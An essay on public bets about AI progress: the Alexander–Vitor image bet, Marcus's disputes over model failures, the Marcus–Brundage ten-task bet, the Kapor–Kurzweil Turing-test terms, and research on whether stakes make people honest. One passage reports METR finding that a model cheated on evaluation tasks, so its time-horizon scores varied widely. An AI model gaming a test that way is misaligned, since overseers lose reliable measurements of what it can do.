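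People drafting a bet tend to leave out claims about mechanism. The document that records the bet between Moll and MacAskill has "AI-driven" in its title, yet its winning condition does not mention AI, and a boom with some other cause would count. The omission matters little there, because few other causes could produce growth of 15 per cent in a year. It matters more in the bet between Alexander and Vitor. Alexander's theory was that a bigger program of much the same kind would fix the pictures, but the terms let him use whichever image model was best, including one built on a different principle. Bettors could add a clause about the cause, but then a judge would have to decide why the economy grew or why the program improved, which is the question the bettors were trying to avoid.

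Some claims about mechanism do have observable consequences. Christiano's list of possible bets included how much of future progress would come from new architectures, the basic designs of neural networks, which a panel could judge from published papers. For the AI Bookie, Welty and colleagues developed a general method that settles a bet by the proportion of papers at major AI conferences that support each side. This makes almost any scientific dispute decidable, but it measures what researchers come to publish. A bettor could be right about the mechanism and lose because the field was slow to agree, or be wrong and win because the idea was fashionable.

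Claims about understanding are the hardest to bet on. If one person thinks a program understands language and another thinks it only imitates people who do, they may still expect exactly the same sentences from it, now and in ten years. In that case *p* equals *r* for every possible test, and there are no odds at which both would want to bet. The sceptic can add a prediction to bet on, as Vitor did when he said that a program without an internal model of the world would keep getting such scenes wrong, but the bet then tests only that prediction.

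## How does a written bet stop the goalposts from moving, and where can they still move?

When enthusiasts complain about moving goalposts, they usually mean the sceptics, and they name Gary Marcus most often. The complaint rests on his lists of things that language models got wrong. In January 2020 he gave GPT-2 a prompt describing four plates with one cookie on each, and it put the total at 24. Another prompt said that he had left some keys in a pub and gone home, and GPT-2 placed the keys in a little tower in England. Marcus took such answers as a sign that the field should consider different approaches. After GPT-3's release, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a new list in *MIT Technology Review*. In one of GPT-3's stories, a teaspoon of grape juice in a glass of cranberry juice killed the drinker. In another, a host who couldn't get a wide table through a doorway sawed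 the door in half.

Alexander reran examples from both lists for Astral Codex Ten in 2022, and a later version of GPT-3 got most of them right. In its answers, the drinker now took a cautious sip, and the host took the legs off the table. Marcus later published errors from tables of American states that he had asked the free version of ChatGPT to make. When somebody gave the same request to a newer model that OpenAI sold by subscription, it listed all fifty states.

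The complaint has some logic behind it. A person's confidence in a view today should be the average of what it would be after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So if a model's wrong answer would make Marcus more confident that language models lack understanding, a correct answer has to make him less confident, at least slightly.

### Marcus's reply

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, accepted in June 2022 that the models were improving and were now more likely to answer any given question correctly. But he and Davis had used the questions only as samples of six general weaknesses: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and a tendency to wander off into non sequiturs. He argued for judging the models by whether other people can find the same kinds of failure with new questions. OpenAI might have added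 his published examples to its training data, and nobody outside the company could check. He said the goalposts had not moved since his and Davis's book *Rebooting AI* (2019), which went to press before either of them had heard of GPT-2.

Davis also had a good objection to Alexander's method, which retested only the questions that the older model had failed and so could show improvements but not declines. If a model answered every question correctly half the time, at random, and never improved, about half of its failures would still pass on a retest. When Davis ran the whole *Technology Review* set on the newer GPT-3, he found a much smaller gain, and some answers were worse than before.

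Judging a model on a kind of question instead of a fixed list is reasonable, since a company can patch the failures on a list. But a kind of question makes a usable goalpost only if somebody says how often a model may fail before the weakness counts as solved. Marcus offered Alexander a bet that he and Davis would find "lots of examples" of failure within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. If they could try 500 questions in a day, a model that fails one in ten would give them 50 examples, and a model that fails one in a hundred would still give them five. The bet didn't specify whether five would count as "lots". Marcus expected the failure rate to fall, since he thought it might take three paragraphs to trip up GPT-4 where one had been enough before, but he named no rate at which he would change his mind.

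Scott Alexander turned the bet down because he too expected them to find plenty of mistakes. He complained that Marcus could not point to any kind of reasoning problem that GPT-type models would never solve, then published five forecasts of his own. He gave a 97 per cent chance that a language model significantly better than those of 2022 "by Gary Marcus' admission" would appear before 2030, which lets Marcus decide whether the forecast came true. He gave a 66 per cent chance that a model would appear before 2030 that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. "Few" and "embarrassing" are as loose as "lots", but he suggested testing whether the model could beat a ten-year-old child on the same questions. He had already put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73 per cent against GPT-3's 63.

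The two men never got as far as fixing the goalpost. They could have done so by having a third person write a few hundred new questions of each kind and keep them secret, and then each naming the error rate that would prove him wrong.

### When is it fair to change the test?

Sometimes when a program passes a test, the right conclusion is that the test was bad. *Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay, compares this to a false summit, where a climber reaches what looked like the top and sees that the mountain goes on. People once thought that knowing many common-sense facts showed understanding, and then language models learned to score highly on quizzes about them. A critic who now says the quizzes measured the wrong thing may be right, but he may also be protecting a conclusion he would never give up.

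To tell the two apart, the essay uses a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Lakatos held that scientists rarely drop a theory at the first result that contradicts it, and that they are often right to adjust some assumption around it instead. He called a series of adjustments progressive if it leads to new predictions, some of which turn out to be true, and degenerating if it only accommodates the awkward results. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory gave it, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. Johann Galle pointed his telescope there and found Neptune. The followers of Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe, kept adding small circles to the planets' orbits, which fitted the old observations but did not lead to new ones.

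A progressive adjustment can still be wrong. Astronomers later tried the same approach with Mercury, whose orbit also didn't match calculations, and predicted a planet they called Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, but the proposal was honest because people could test it by looking for the planet.

Someone who abandons an AI test after a program has passed it should be able to point to a fault in the test that would have mattered just as much if the program had failed. They should then name a new test, and say which result would count against them, before they know the result. If they only say that the program still isn't really intelligent, they have moved the goalposts.

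The essay's example of an honest revision is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that grew out of a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, and built the puzzles to measure it. Models scored about 5 per cent at first. OpenAI's o3 reached about 80 per cent in late 2024, and a few months later Chollet and his colleagues released a second version, on which models took about a year to reach nearly human level. A third version followed in March 2026. It tests whether a system can explore an unfamiliar environment, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The essay quotes scores below half a per cent for that spring's leading models.

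The essay may be too lenient toward the test's designers. Designers can try puzzles on current models and keep the ones the models fail, so predicting that current models will fail the test takes little foresight. A prediction of how long the test will last is more informative. The first version lasted about five years and the second about one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do most of the third version within six months of the test's release. Each revision was fair by Lakatos's standard, because its makers risked a result that could embarrass them. But the shrinking intervals support the people who expected fast progress.

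Marcus's record is mixed by the same criterion. He predicted that larger models would go on inventing facts, and they did. But when he explained each corrected answer as richer parroting of more text, he did not say which answers parroting could never produce, so no correct answer could count against him. A written bet can help with this fault, because an opponent will refuse to sign until he knows how he could win.

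### Before the deadline

After both sides sign, the standard can still shift while the bet is open, when someone has to declare a winner, or after the loser has paid. While the bet is open, the written terms work like an ordinary contract, so a change proposed by one side counts only if the other agrees.

Alexander broke this rule in the image bet when he replaced the humans with robots, though he was on the side that usually complains about moving goalposts. In September 2022 he acknowledged on Astral Codex Ten that robots were not in the original bet, then used his own change as a reason to be lenient about the farmer. Three years later, in his second victory post there, he wrote that "we agreed" robots could stand in for humans. Vitor replied that they had never agreed to this. The disagreement no longer affected the result, because ChatGPT 4o drew human beings, but it shows how someone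 who changes a bet's terms alone can later remember the change as one both sides wanted.

Alexander also changed the date. The terms called for one test, on 1 June 2025, using the best model of that day. By claiming victory after three months, he in effect let himself win as soon as any model passed at any time, which made the bet considerably better for him. Suppose a generous grader has a one in five chance of passing a model that doesn't deserve it. With a single test, the chance of a false victory is 20 per cent. With four rounds of testing, roughly the number that took place between 2022 and 2025, and the right to stop at the first success, it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent.

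Vitor learned of Alexander's claim of victory when he found hundreds of comments treating the bet as over. He later wrote that it was hard to push back against such pressure, and that when Alexander withdrew the claim, Alexander apologised to several well-known people but not to Vitor. In July 2025, Alexander acknowledged on Astral Codex Ten that he had changed the terms to get around a model's limitations, claimed victory, retracted the claim, apologised for it and claimed victory again, all without consulting Vitor. He called this bad behaviour and apologised to Vitor.

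Outsiders could notice the change because the bet was written down, and anyone could compare the five prompts with the pictures of robots. But the text could not make up for the difference in standing between a famous blogger and one of his commenters. Vitor had a right to refuse the change, but effectively nobody asked him.

### At settlement

When a bet is judged, people argue about words they thought were clear. The image bet required a scene to be "correct in every particular", which sounds strict, but Alexander found three such scenes in Imagen's pictures and Surge AI's raters found one.

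Some readers objected even to the final pictures, which won the bet. One with an interest in stained glass pointed out that the dark lines in the raven picture, which should represent the metal strips between pieces of glass, often did not connect, and he would have scored the set four out of five. Another saw no sign that the man in the cat picture was in a factory, and thought the background looked more like an old boiler room. Somebody doubted that the fox was a fox, since its face lacked a snout, and several people said the basketball was orange. If all these objections were accepted, only the llama picture would pass, so the same wording applied to the same pictures could give any score from one to five out of five. However, no single reader made all the complaints, most of those who complained still thought Alexander had won, and the terms would have allowed nine more attempts at each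 prompt.

Careful drafting can't prevent this kind of disagreement, because the next picture will always contain something the drafters did not think of. But bettors can name a judge whose reading counts. One could argue with Gwern's ruling that the ball was red, but both bettors had agreed in 2022 to accept his decisions. His reasons were also public, so readers could see how narrow the point was.

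A judge helps only if he still has the job when the question comes up. Edwin Chen of Surge AI replaced Gwern for the 2022 and 2024 gradings, although the bet's terms did not mention Chen. This further departure from the contract hurt Alexander, who might have had an easier time with Gwern. Chen also had no duty to be available, as Alexander found when he wanted a ruling in late 2024.

### After the result

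A bet does least to limit what people say after it is settled. Once the loser has paid, he can still argue that the result means little, while the winner argues that it means a great deal.

Vitor readily conceded, but added that the examples had been too easy and that he would have won if the deadline had been two years instead of three. The gradings support him on the deadline, as no model had three passes from an independent grader by June 2024. His objection to the examples is more credible because he didn't first raise it after he lost. He had already called the terms too easy in his defence of betting, which he wrote while the bet was still open. Even that came after Alexander's first claim of victory, so it carries less weight than an objection made before anyone had graded a picture. Vitor also still held that fitting several instructions together was a central weakness of current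 AI. He gave a new example, in which Anthropic's Claude, asked to add a small feature to a script, returned a broken script half as long. He attached no date or threshold to this wider claim, so once again nobody can settle it.

Alexander also had an awkward result to explain. ChatGPT 4o got the picture wrong when he gave it a much harder prompt, for a fox that wears lipstick, holds a red basketball, reads a newspaper with a given headline and has a raven on its shoulder carrying a key. He suggested that the program was like a person trying to remember a long instruction heard once, and that the trouble would go away when AI could draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and continue. This explanation protects his view that machine pattern-matching and human understanding differ only in degree. It is also a prediction, so it passes half of Lakatos's test, and he invited readers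 to bet on it but gave no date.

Marcus, who was never a party to the bet, did not dispute the win but argued that Alexander was reading too much into it. The two disagree about what the pictures show, but they now agree on who predicted what, which they did not before the bet.

To limit argument afterwards, bettors can write down in advance what the outcome would mean, as Marcus did in his next large bet.

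### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus and Brundage signed their bet on 30 December 2024. They took ten tasks from two sets of challenges for AI that Marcus had published in earlier essays. They left out everything that needed a body, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result would not depend on progress in robotics. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027. The tasks range from things an ordinary adult can do to things almost nobody can, and nearly all of them contain a word that the judges will have to interpret.

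| What the AI must do | What the judges must decide |
|---|---|
| Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | how to check that it knew when to laugh |
| Read new novels and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | how many wrong answers "reliably" allows |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | whether they match the obituaries in the *New York Times* |
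| Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | how many games it may fail |
| Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | whom the briefs have to persuade |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who is not an expert | how hard to look for bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction, almost unaided | what "Pulitzer-caliber" means |
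| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays, almost unaided | whether a script can show this before anyone films it |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries, almost unaided | how to tell without decades of hindsight |
| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that software can verify | which papers to use |

The threshold makes the bet's vaguest word, "caliber", the most important one. Brundage needs AI to do eight of the ten tasks, and three of the ten depend on that word. Even if AI does the other seven, he still needs a book, a screenplay or a discovery to pass. He can therefore win only if the judges rule that a machine's work is of prize-winning quality. People who award prizes find this hard to agree on; in 2012 the Pulitzer board considered three finalists for fiction and gave the prize to none of them.

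The two men left the meaning of the word to a panel of judges, whom they will choose by mutual agreement. The judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. They can also credit a task that no system has performed, if they think it was feasible by the deadline with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This clause protects Brundage from losing merely because nobody bothered to build something with no commercial use. But the judges may then have to estimate what an AI could have done, whereas the judge of a simpler bet would only check what it did. Ten separate programs would not count, although some adaptation to each task is allowed.

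They have since changed the terms, in a way that contrasts with the change over the robots. The mathematician Daniel Litt objected that the last task was badly framed, since a proof may rely on theorems that nobody has yet put into a form a computer can check. He discussed this with Davis, who had devised the task, and the published terms now limit the test to proofs that rest on existing libraries of formal mathematics, or can be traced back to them with a little extra reading. They also set the pass mark at 20 papers out of 20. The change makes the task fairer and its result clearer, and it came with an explanation at a time when nobody knew which side it would help. The terms still leave blank how much extra reading is allowed.

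Marcus and Brundage also agreed in advance that if AI manages eight tasks, both will regard it as strong evidence that general AI has arrived. Marcus could still change his mind in 2028, but he would be contradicting what he signed. They did not agree on what a lower score would show, so if AI manages seven tasks, they could still largely disagree about what that result means.

Both men have pledged to give their stakes, $2,000 and $20,000, to charity whoever wins, so losing means only that the opponent chooses where the money goes. A later note warns readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the 10 to 1 odds. The warning is fair, because the odds imply only that he thinks his chance of winning is at least 9 per cent, and he may think it is as high as 99 per cent.

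With fifteen months to go, most of the evidence on the ten tasks comes from related achievements. YouTube viewers have been able to ask Google's Gemini questions about a video since at least 2025. This is relevant to the film task and probably the novel task, but summarising a plot does not prove that a model can identify the funny moments. The biography and legal brief tasks depend on whether a model has stopped inventing things, and one that usually avoids it has not obviously met the terms. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, but Anthropic's engineers are experts, and the bet requires bug-free code for a non-expert.

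AI has progressed the most in a short time on the video-game task. Astra now does well on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, though these games are much smaller than commercial ones. On mathematics, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) announced 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A company that chooses which of its own results to formalise has an easier task than a program that must get 20 out of 20 on other people's papers.

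Of the three tasks defined with the word "caliber", the scientific discovery has led to the most instructive dispute. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The *New York Times* asked how much of the discovery was Claude's work in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), and a group in Copenhagen said that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Judges ruling on such a case may spend longer on "little or no human involvement" than on "Nobel-caliber". There is no comparable claim about books or screenplays, and the verdict on each depends on the panelists' taste.

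### Predictions without an opponent

Marcus has also made predictions that nobody bet against, and they show what an opponent contributes. For 2024 he predicted seven things:

- between seven and ten models at the level of GPT-4;
- no massive advance, meaning no GPT-5 or a disappointing one;
- price wars;
- very little lasting advantage for any company;
- no robust solution to hallucinations;
- modest lasting adoption by corporations;
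- modest profits, split between seven and ten companies.

At the end of the year he gave himself seven out of seven. He asked another writer for a critique, and that writer gave him 3.25, conceding that four was arguable but five would be a stretch.

They agreed on the price wars and the hallucinations. On the number of models, the critic counted more than 20, from over ten companies, using a database of how much computing went into each. Marcus answered that there had been very few when he made the prediction, and that he deserved credit for foreseeing how common they would become. They disagreed most sharply about the massive advance. The critic judged the prediction by its main clause and pointed to the reasoning models that OpenAI announced that year, which he thought mattered more than a GPT-5 would have. Marcus pointed to the words in brackets, where he had named GPT-5 as his yardstick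 at a time when many people expected it soon. Forecasters in January 2024 had put the chance of GPT-5 before the end of the year at 76 per cent, and it did not come, so he had taken a real risk and been right.

Both readings of the sentence are defensible. "Modest lasting adoption" is also ambiguous, since it can mean adoption that is modest and will last, or adoption of which only a modest part will last. Marcus called the critique uncharitable. The critic had chosen to compare each prediction with its opposite and judge which fit the year better, a method Marcus had not agreed to. An opponent with money at stake would probably have asked in January 2024 what would happen if there were no GPT-5 but something else just as impressive, and neither side would have lost anything by answering then.

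### When a number has several readings

A bet that uses numbers instead of words can still be disputed if the measuring procedure leaves something open. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* with two scores for the same model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The scores differed because the foundation used two harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The higher one comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to help the model manage what it keeps in view during a long game.

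If two people had bet in the spring on whether any model would reach 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year, both could have claimed to have won after 3 September, even though the bet had a number, a deadline and a respected institution to do the scoring. The pessimist would have the better case, because the foundation treats the standard harness as the basis for comparing models. The optimist could reply that nobody uses a model without software around it, so Astra with good software shows what AI could do that September. They would be disagreeing about whether the bet was on the model or on the whole system, which the 90 per cent threshold doesn't specify.

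METR, a research organisation, ran into a worse version of this in June 2026. It usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it obtained 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures lowers the figure, and counting them as successes raises it. Neither choice is obviously right, because the model did not do the task as intended but may well have been able to. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

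The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of between four and five doublings. If time horizons double every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, the decision about how to treat cheating changes the result by as much as about a year and a half of progress would. A bet on whether horizons will reach 100 hours in 2026 would depend almost entirely on that decision, and someone who drafted its terms in 2024 might not have considered cheating. Bettors can reduce the risk by specifying the harness, the version of the test and the treatment of disputed runs, and by appointing a judge to settle anything the terms don't cover.

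### The Turing-test bet for 2029

Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil took such precautions very early. In 2002 they became the first pair to bet on Long Bets, a site run by the Long Now Foundation. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kapor bet against it. They each put up $10,000, for charity.

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as thinking if people who exchanged written messages with it could not tell it from a human. He predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. This leaves much unspecified, including who the questioners are and how hard they try, and programmers of quite simple chatbots have announced that their programs passed.

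Kapor and Kurzweil therefore wrote their own rules. Three human judges interview four candidates, a computer and three people, and spend two hours with each. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must also be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The best-known recent claim of a pass is Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was which. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of person, participants picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the actual human. That easily passes Turing's own standard. It doesn't settle the bet under the 2002 rules, because a judge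 with two hours can return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate something new and see whether it has learned it, or wait for it to slip. Kurzweil may still win well before the deadline, but only with a computer that gets through those longer interviews.

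## Do the stakes make people say what they believe?

People can sign a bet for attention or for fun, so a signature does not prove that they believe what they signed. Defenders of betting answer that people will speak more carefully if mistakes cost them money. Immanuel Kant made this point in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A824/B852), where he called betting the usual touchstone for telling firm belief from mere persuasion. In the passage, which Econlib quotes, a man states his views as if he could not be wrong, until someone offers him a bet. He would happily stake one ducat, but at ten he notices for the first time that he may be mistaken. Bet On It's *A Bet Disconcerts Him* includes the next lines, in which Kant raises the stake to the happiness of a whole life and the man loses his confidence.

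*Kant's wager?* (Merle, 2025) discusses a later passage in which Kant writes that, if experience could ever settle the question, he might well bet everything he had that at least one of the planets we can see is inhabited. Nobody could settle it in the 1780s, so he risked nothing by writing this.

The best-known version of the argument that stakes make people honest comes from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who made it during the 2012 American presidential election. The forecaster Nate Silver gave Barack Obama a 73.6 per cent chance of winning. The television host Joe Scarborough thought the race was 50-50 and called Silver a joke. Silver then offered to bet him $1,000, later $2,000, on an Obama victory, with the money to go to the Red Cross (The Week, *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*). The public editor of the *New York Times*, which carried Silver's blog, disapproved.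 Tabarrok replied in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012) that the paper should require its pundits to bet. He took willingness to bet as a sign of honest belief, because a bet costs a bullshitter more than it costs somebody who knows the subject.

Suppose a pundit says he is 90 per cent sure of something, and a reader asks him to stake $90 against $10. If he means it, he expects to break even. If he privately thinks the chance is 80 per cent, this tax is an expected loss of $10, and if he thinks it is 50 per cent, the expected loss is $40.

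Tabarrok also answered the worry that a forecaster who bets on Obama will start to want Obama to win. At the odds his own model implied, Silver should have been willing to take either side, so he could choose by tossing a coin. The newspaper could bet part of his salary for him and keep the side secret until after the election. Silver would then gain nothing by favouring a candidate, and would lose money only if his probabilities were wrong.

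In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013), Tabarrok added that taxing something usually reduces its supply. He expected people who might have to bet to think harder and speak more precisely, whether or not anyone accepted the bet. His co-blogger, the economist Tyler Cowen, feared that an obligation to bet would tax ideas in general. Bryan Caplan answered in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that the obligation taxes people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when others correct them. That seems a fair compromise. Alexander was thinking out loud when he gave image generators a few months to improve, and before he had any money at risk, he was able to change this to three years.

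### Paying people to be right

Political scientists have tested the argument on American party supporters, who tend to answer factual questions in ways that suit their side. Unemployment fell from 7.1 to 5.5 per cent during Ronald Reagan's presidency, but in a 1988 survey only about 30 per cent of strong Democrats said it had improved, against more than 80 per cent of strong Republicans. Either the two groups held different beliefs about unemployment, or some Democrats were using the question to complain about Reagan.

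Bullock, Gerber, Huber and Hill asked two groups of people factual questions about politics (the study is discussed in Tabarrok's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay*, Marginal Revolution, 2013). They entered only the second group in a raffle for an Amazon gift card, with a better chance of winning for each correct answer. The gap between the parties' answers was about 55 per cent smaller in that group. In another experiment they also offered a smaller reward for admitting ignorance, and the gap shrank by about 80 per cent. Many of the people who had given their party's answer apparently did not know the correct one.

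Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, ran two similar experiments, with 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. They asked about matters such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of Americans without health insurance, and paid some respondents for each correct answer, $1 in 2004 and $2 in 2008. Without payment, 39.6 per cent of answers were wrong in the direction that flattered the respondent's party and 28.1 per cent were wrong in the unflattering direction. The difference, 11.5 points, was their measure of bias. Payment reduced it to 6.1 points, mainly because people got more answers right.

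In the 2008 experiment, a third group got no money, only an on-screen message that the questions had right and wrong answers, that accuracy was really important, and that they would see their score at the end. The bias was 9.9 points in the group that got neither money nor the message, 3.8 points in the paid group, and 3.4 points in the message group. With only 200 to 250 people in each group, the experiment is too small to show that the message works exactly as well as $2, but it suggests that money is only one of several ways to make people take a factual question seriously. The paid group also knew that they would see their scores. A public bet with a judge gives both sides a score even if the stake is only a dollar, which may be why $100 was enough to keep Alexander and Vitor arguing about details for three years.

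Among people who were neither paid nor urged to be accurate, those who knew most about politics were the most biased, and incentives removed this pattern. That is encouraging for bets on AI, since most people who make them know a lot about the subject. But the incentives had only about half as much effect when the questions named President Bush. The drop could be due to chance, but if it is real, a stake may do less to keep people honest in a dispute between well-known rivals than in an anonymous survey.

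Payment may make people work out a better answer rather than reveal a belief they were hiding. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a 2019 review article, points out that people often make up their answers to survey questions on the spot, so they may have had no belief to hide. People who have to name a year for human-level AI are often in the same position, and Vitor described his own bet as a way of making his intuitions more precise.

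Some bias remained in every paid group. A stake discourages people from saying what they do not believe, but it does not make their beliefs correct, so someone who has sincerely talked himself into a mistake will willingly bet on it.

### Real money and play money

If money matters, prediction markets that use real money should forecast better than those that use play money. In *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (2004), Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers, Pennock and Galebach compared prices for 208 American football games from the 2003 season on TradeSports, where people bet dollars, and NewsFutures, where they bet play money. The two sites predicted the winners about equally well. Rosenbloom and Notz compared the same sites in 2006 on a wider range of events. They again found little difference for sports, but the real-money prices were more accurate on other subjects.

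AI forecasts are more like those other subjects, so the second study is a reason for some caution about play-money prices such as Manifold's. But neither study compares stakes with no stakes, because people who trade points still care about their rank. Tabarrok was probably right that markets with small stakes work well, though he gave no figures. They may work because traders dislike losing in front of other traders.

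### What an accepted bet shows

The implied probability of an accepted bet is only a lower bound, so Silver's offer of even money on Obama showed only that he put the chance at 50 per cent or above. Someone could have narrowed down his estimate by offering him worse and worse odds until he refused. If he would stake $3 but not $4 to win $1, his estimate lies between 75 and 80 per cent. Tabarrok's coin toss gives an exact figure, because a person will take either side of a bet only at the odds that match his probability.

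Even the lower bound fails if the bet protects the bettor against some other loss. *[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* recounts this objection, which the economist Noah Smith raised to Tabarrok. A translator who fears that AI will take her job might bet $1,000 at even odds that it will, although she thinks the chance is only 40 per cent. She expects to lose $200 on average, but if she wins, the money arrives when she most needs it, as with insurance. Smith also made bets with two people who each thought him an idiot, arranged so that he could not lose overall. Tabarrok granted that neither bet revealed what Smith believed, but he thought such cases rare, because most personal bets concern events that nobody can trade elsewhere, such as his own bet with Caplan on how an expert would answer a particular question.

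Cowen goes further and compares small personal bets to supporting a sports team, because people make them to express loyalty and the winner gains mostly pride. This is probably true of many $100 bets, and of bets like Marcus and Brundage's, where the money goes to charity. But pride is also a stake, and a fan who has to predict the score publicly under his own name will often be more careful than when he is just cheering.

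### What a refusal shows

People draw much stronger conclusions from refusals. During the 2012 election, the blogger Razib Khan pressed readers who doubted the polls to bet with him, and by his own account came close to harassing them. Few accepted, and he concluded in Discover's *Nate Silver will tax your crap* that most of the doubters were bullshitters, perhaps without knowing it, because people with real confidence would have been eager to take his money.

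Kant's test seems to support Khan, but it assumes that a convinced person always bets, and plenty of convinced people have good reasons not to. Merle sets out the logic. If anyone who firmly holds a claim will bet on it, then someone who won't bet does not firmly hold it. This reasoning is valid, but it proves nothing about people who accept a bet, because they may have other reasons for betting.

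The table quantifies some of these reasons. It shows how confident a person must be of winning before an even-money bet is worth taking.

| Situation | Chance of winning he needs |
|---|---|
| He cares only about expected money, and the loser pays at once | 50% |
| He would always pay, but there is a one in five chance that his opponent would not | 56% |
| He would stake $10,000 of his $20,000 savings, and halving them would hurt as much as doubling them would help | 63% |
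| Both sides hand over their stakes now for ten years without interest, and he could earn 4% a year elsewhere | 74% |

The last row matters most for AI because many of the bets run for years. If both sides could earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere, each would need to be at least 74 per cent sure of winning. Someone who thinks human-level AI is 70 per cent likely within ten years would turn the bet down, and so would an opponent who thinks it is 30 per cent likely, even though they sincerely hold very different views. Bettors can avoid this cost by paying only at the end, but then each has to trust a stranger to pay a decade later. The law may not help, since many American states won't enforce a private wager.

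Other reasons for refusing a bet are harder to quantify. The standards editor of the *New York Times* said he would not want betting to become newsroom practice, so a journalist may refuse because of his employer. Dourado notes in *Some points on betting* that he often receives belligerent or odd challenges, and that Cowen, who has more than twenty times as many Twitter followers, must find it exhausting. A famous person who bet with everyone who asked would have little time for anything else. He also has more reputation to lose than an unknown challenger does.

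Sometimes a person's stated view gives them no reason to accept the bet they are offered. If Scarborough really thought the election was 50-50, he could expect no gain on average from Silver's even-money bet. At the odds from Silver's own model, he could have staked $26.40 on Mitt Romney to win $73.60, an expected gain of $23.60 on his 50-50 estimate. Refusing that bet would have been stronger evidence that he didn't believe his stated odds. Alexander turned down Marcus's bet about GPT-4's mistakes because he expected Marcus to find them.

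Marcus drew the same kind of conclusion as Khan from a much larger offer. In 2022 Elon Musk said that artificial general intelligence was more likely than not by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that he was wrong. Within hours, others who agreed with Marcus had raised the total to $500,000. Musk did not take the bet. Marcus (2022) wrote in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* that Musk "didn't have the guts to accept, which tells you a lot."

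Musk's failure to take Marcus's bet tells us very little about what he believed. If he thought the chance was 55 per cent, which fits "more likely than not", he could expect to gain $50,000 from an even bet of $500,000. His fortune was then around $200 billion, so the full stake was like a dollar to someone with $400,000, too little to influence his decision. He would also have had to spend time negotiating terms with a critic, and a loss would have made headlines. He could have declined for those reasons whether he thought the chance was 20 per cent or 90. Marcus could fairly complain that Musk made a striking forecast and accepted no penalty for being wrong, but that complaint is about accountability, not about whether Musk believed the forecast.

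An offer that nobody accepts is also weak evidence of the challenger's sincerity, because he risks money only if someone takes the bet. Marcus had good reason to expect Musk to ignore him. Marcus's later bet with Brundage is better evidence of his views, since Brundage signed it.

A refusal is most informative when a frequent bettor turns down a small, short-term bet with someone he trusts, at odds that look good given his own stated probability. Khan's readers were strangers to him, and most of them had probably never bet on a forecast.

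### When the winner cannot enjoy the money

Bets on an economic transformation have a further problem, because the outcome that wins the bet may also change what money is worth to the winner. Under Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, Karnofsky receives $5,000 if by the end of 2044 the world economy has been at least four times its 2024 size or at most half of it, and otherwise he pays $1,000. At those stakes he breaks even if his chance of winning is about 17 per cent. Ordinary growth of 3 per cent a year would make the economy 1.8 times as large by then. If it quadruples instead and Karnofsky's income keeps pace, he will be 2.2 times as rich as he would otherwise have been, and an extra dollar may be worth less than half as much to him. On that assumption, a bet on the boom alone would need about a 31 per cent chance of success to be worth taking. If the economy has halved, the money might matter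 a great deal to him or buy almost nothing.

Caplan and Karnofsky seem to care more about the record than the money. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the bet is settled, nobody pays, but a backup judge still names a winner. The loser must concede publicly within three months. Caplan judges the bet himself, so Karnofsky has to trust him to rule against himself if he loses.

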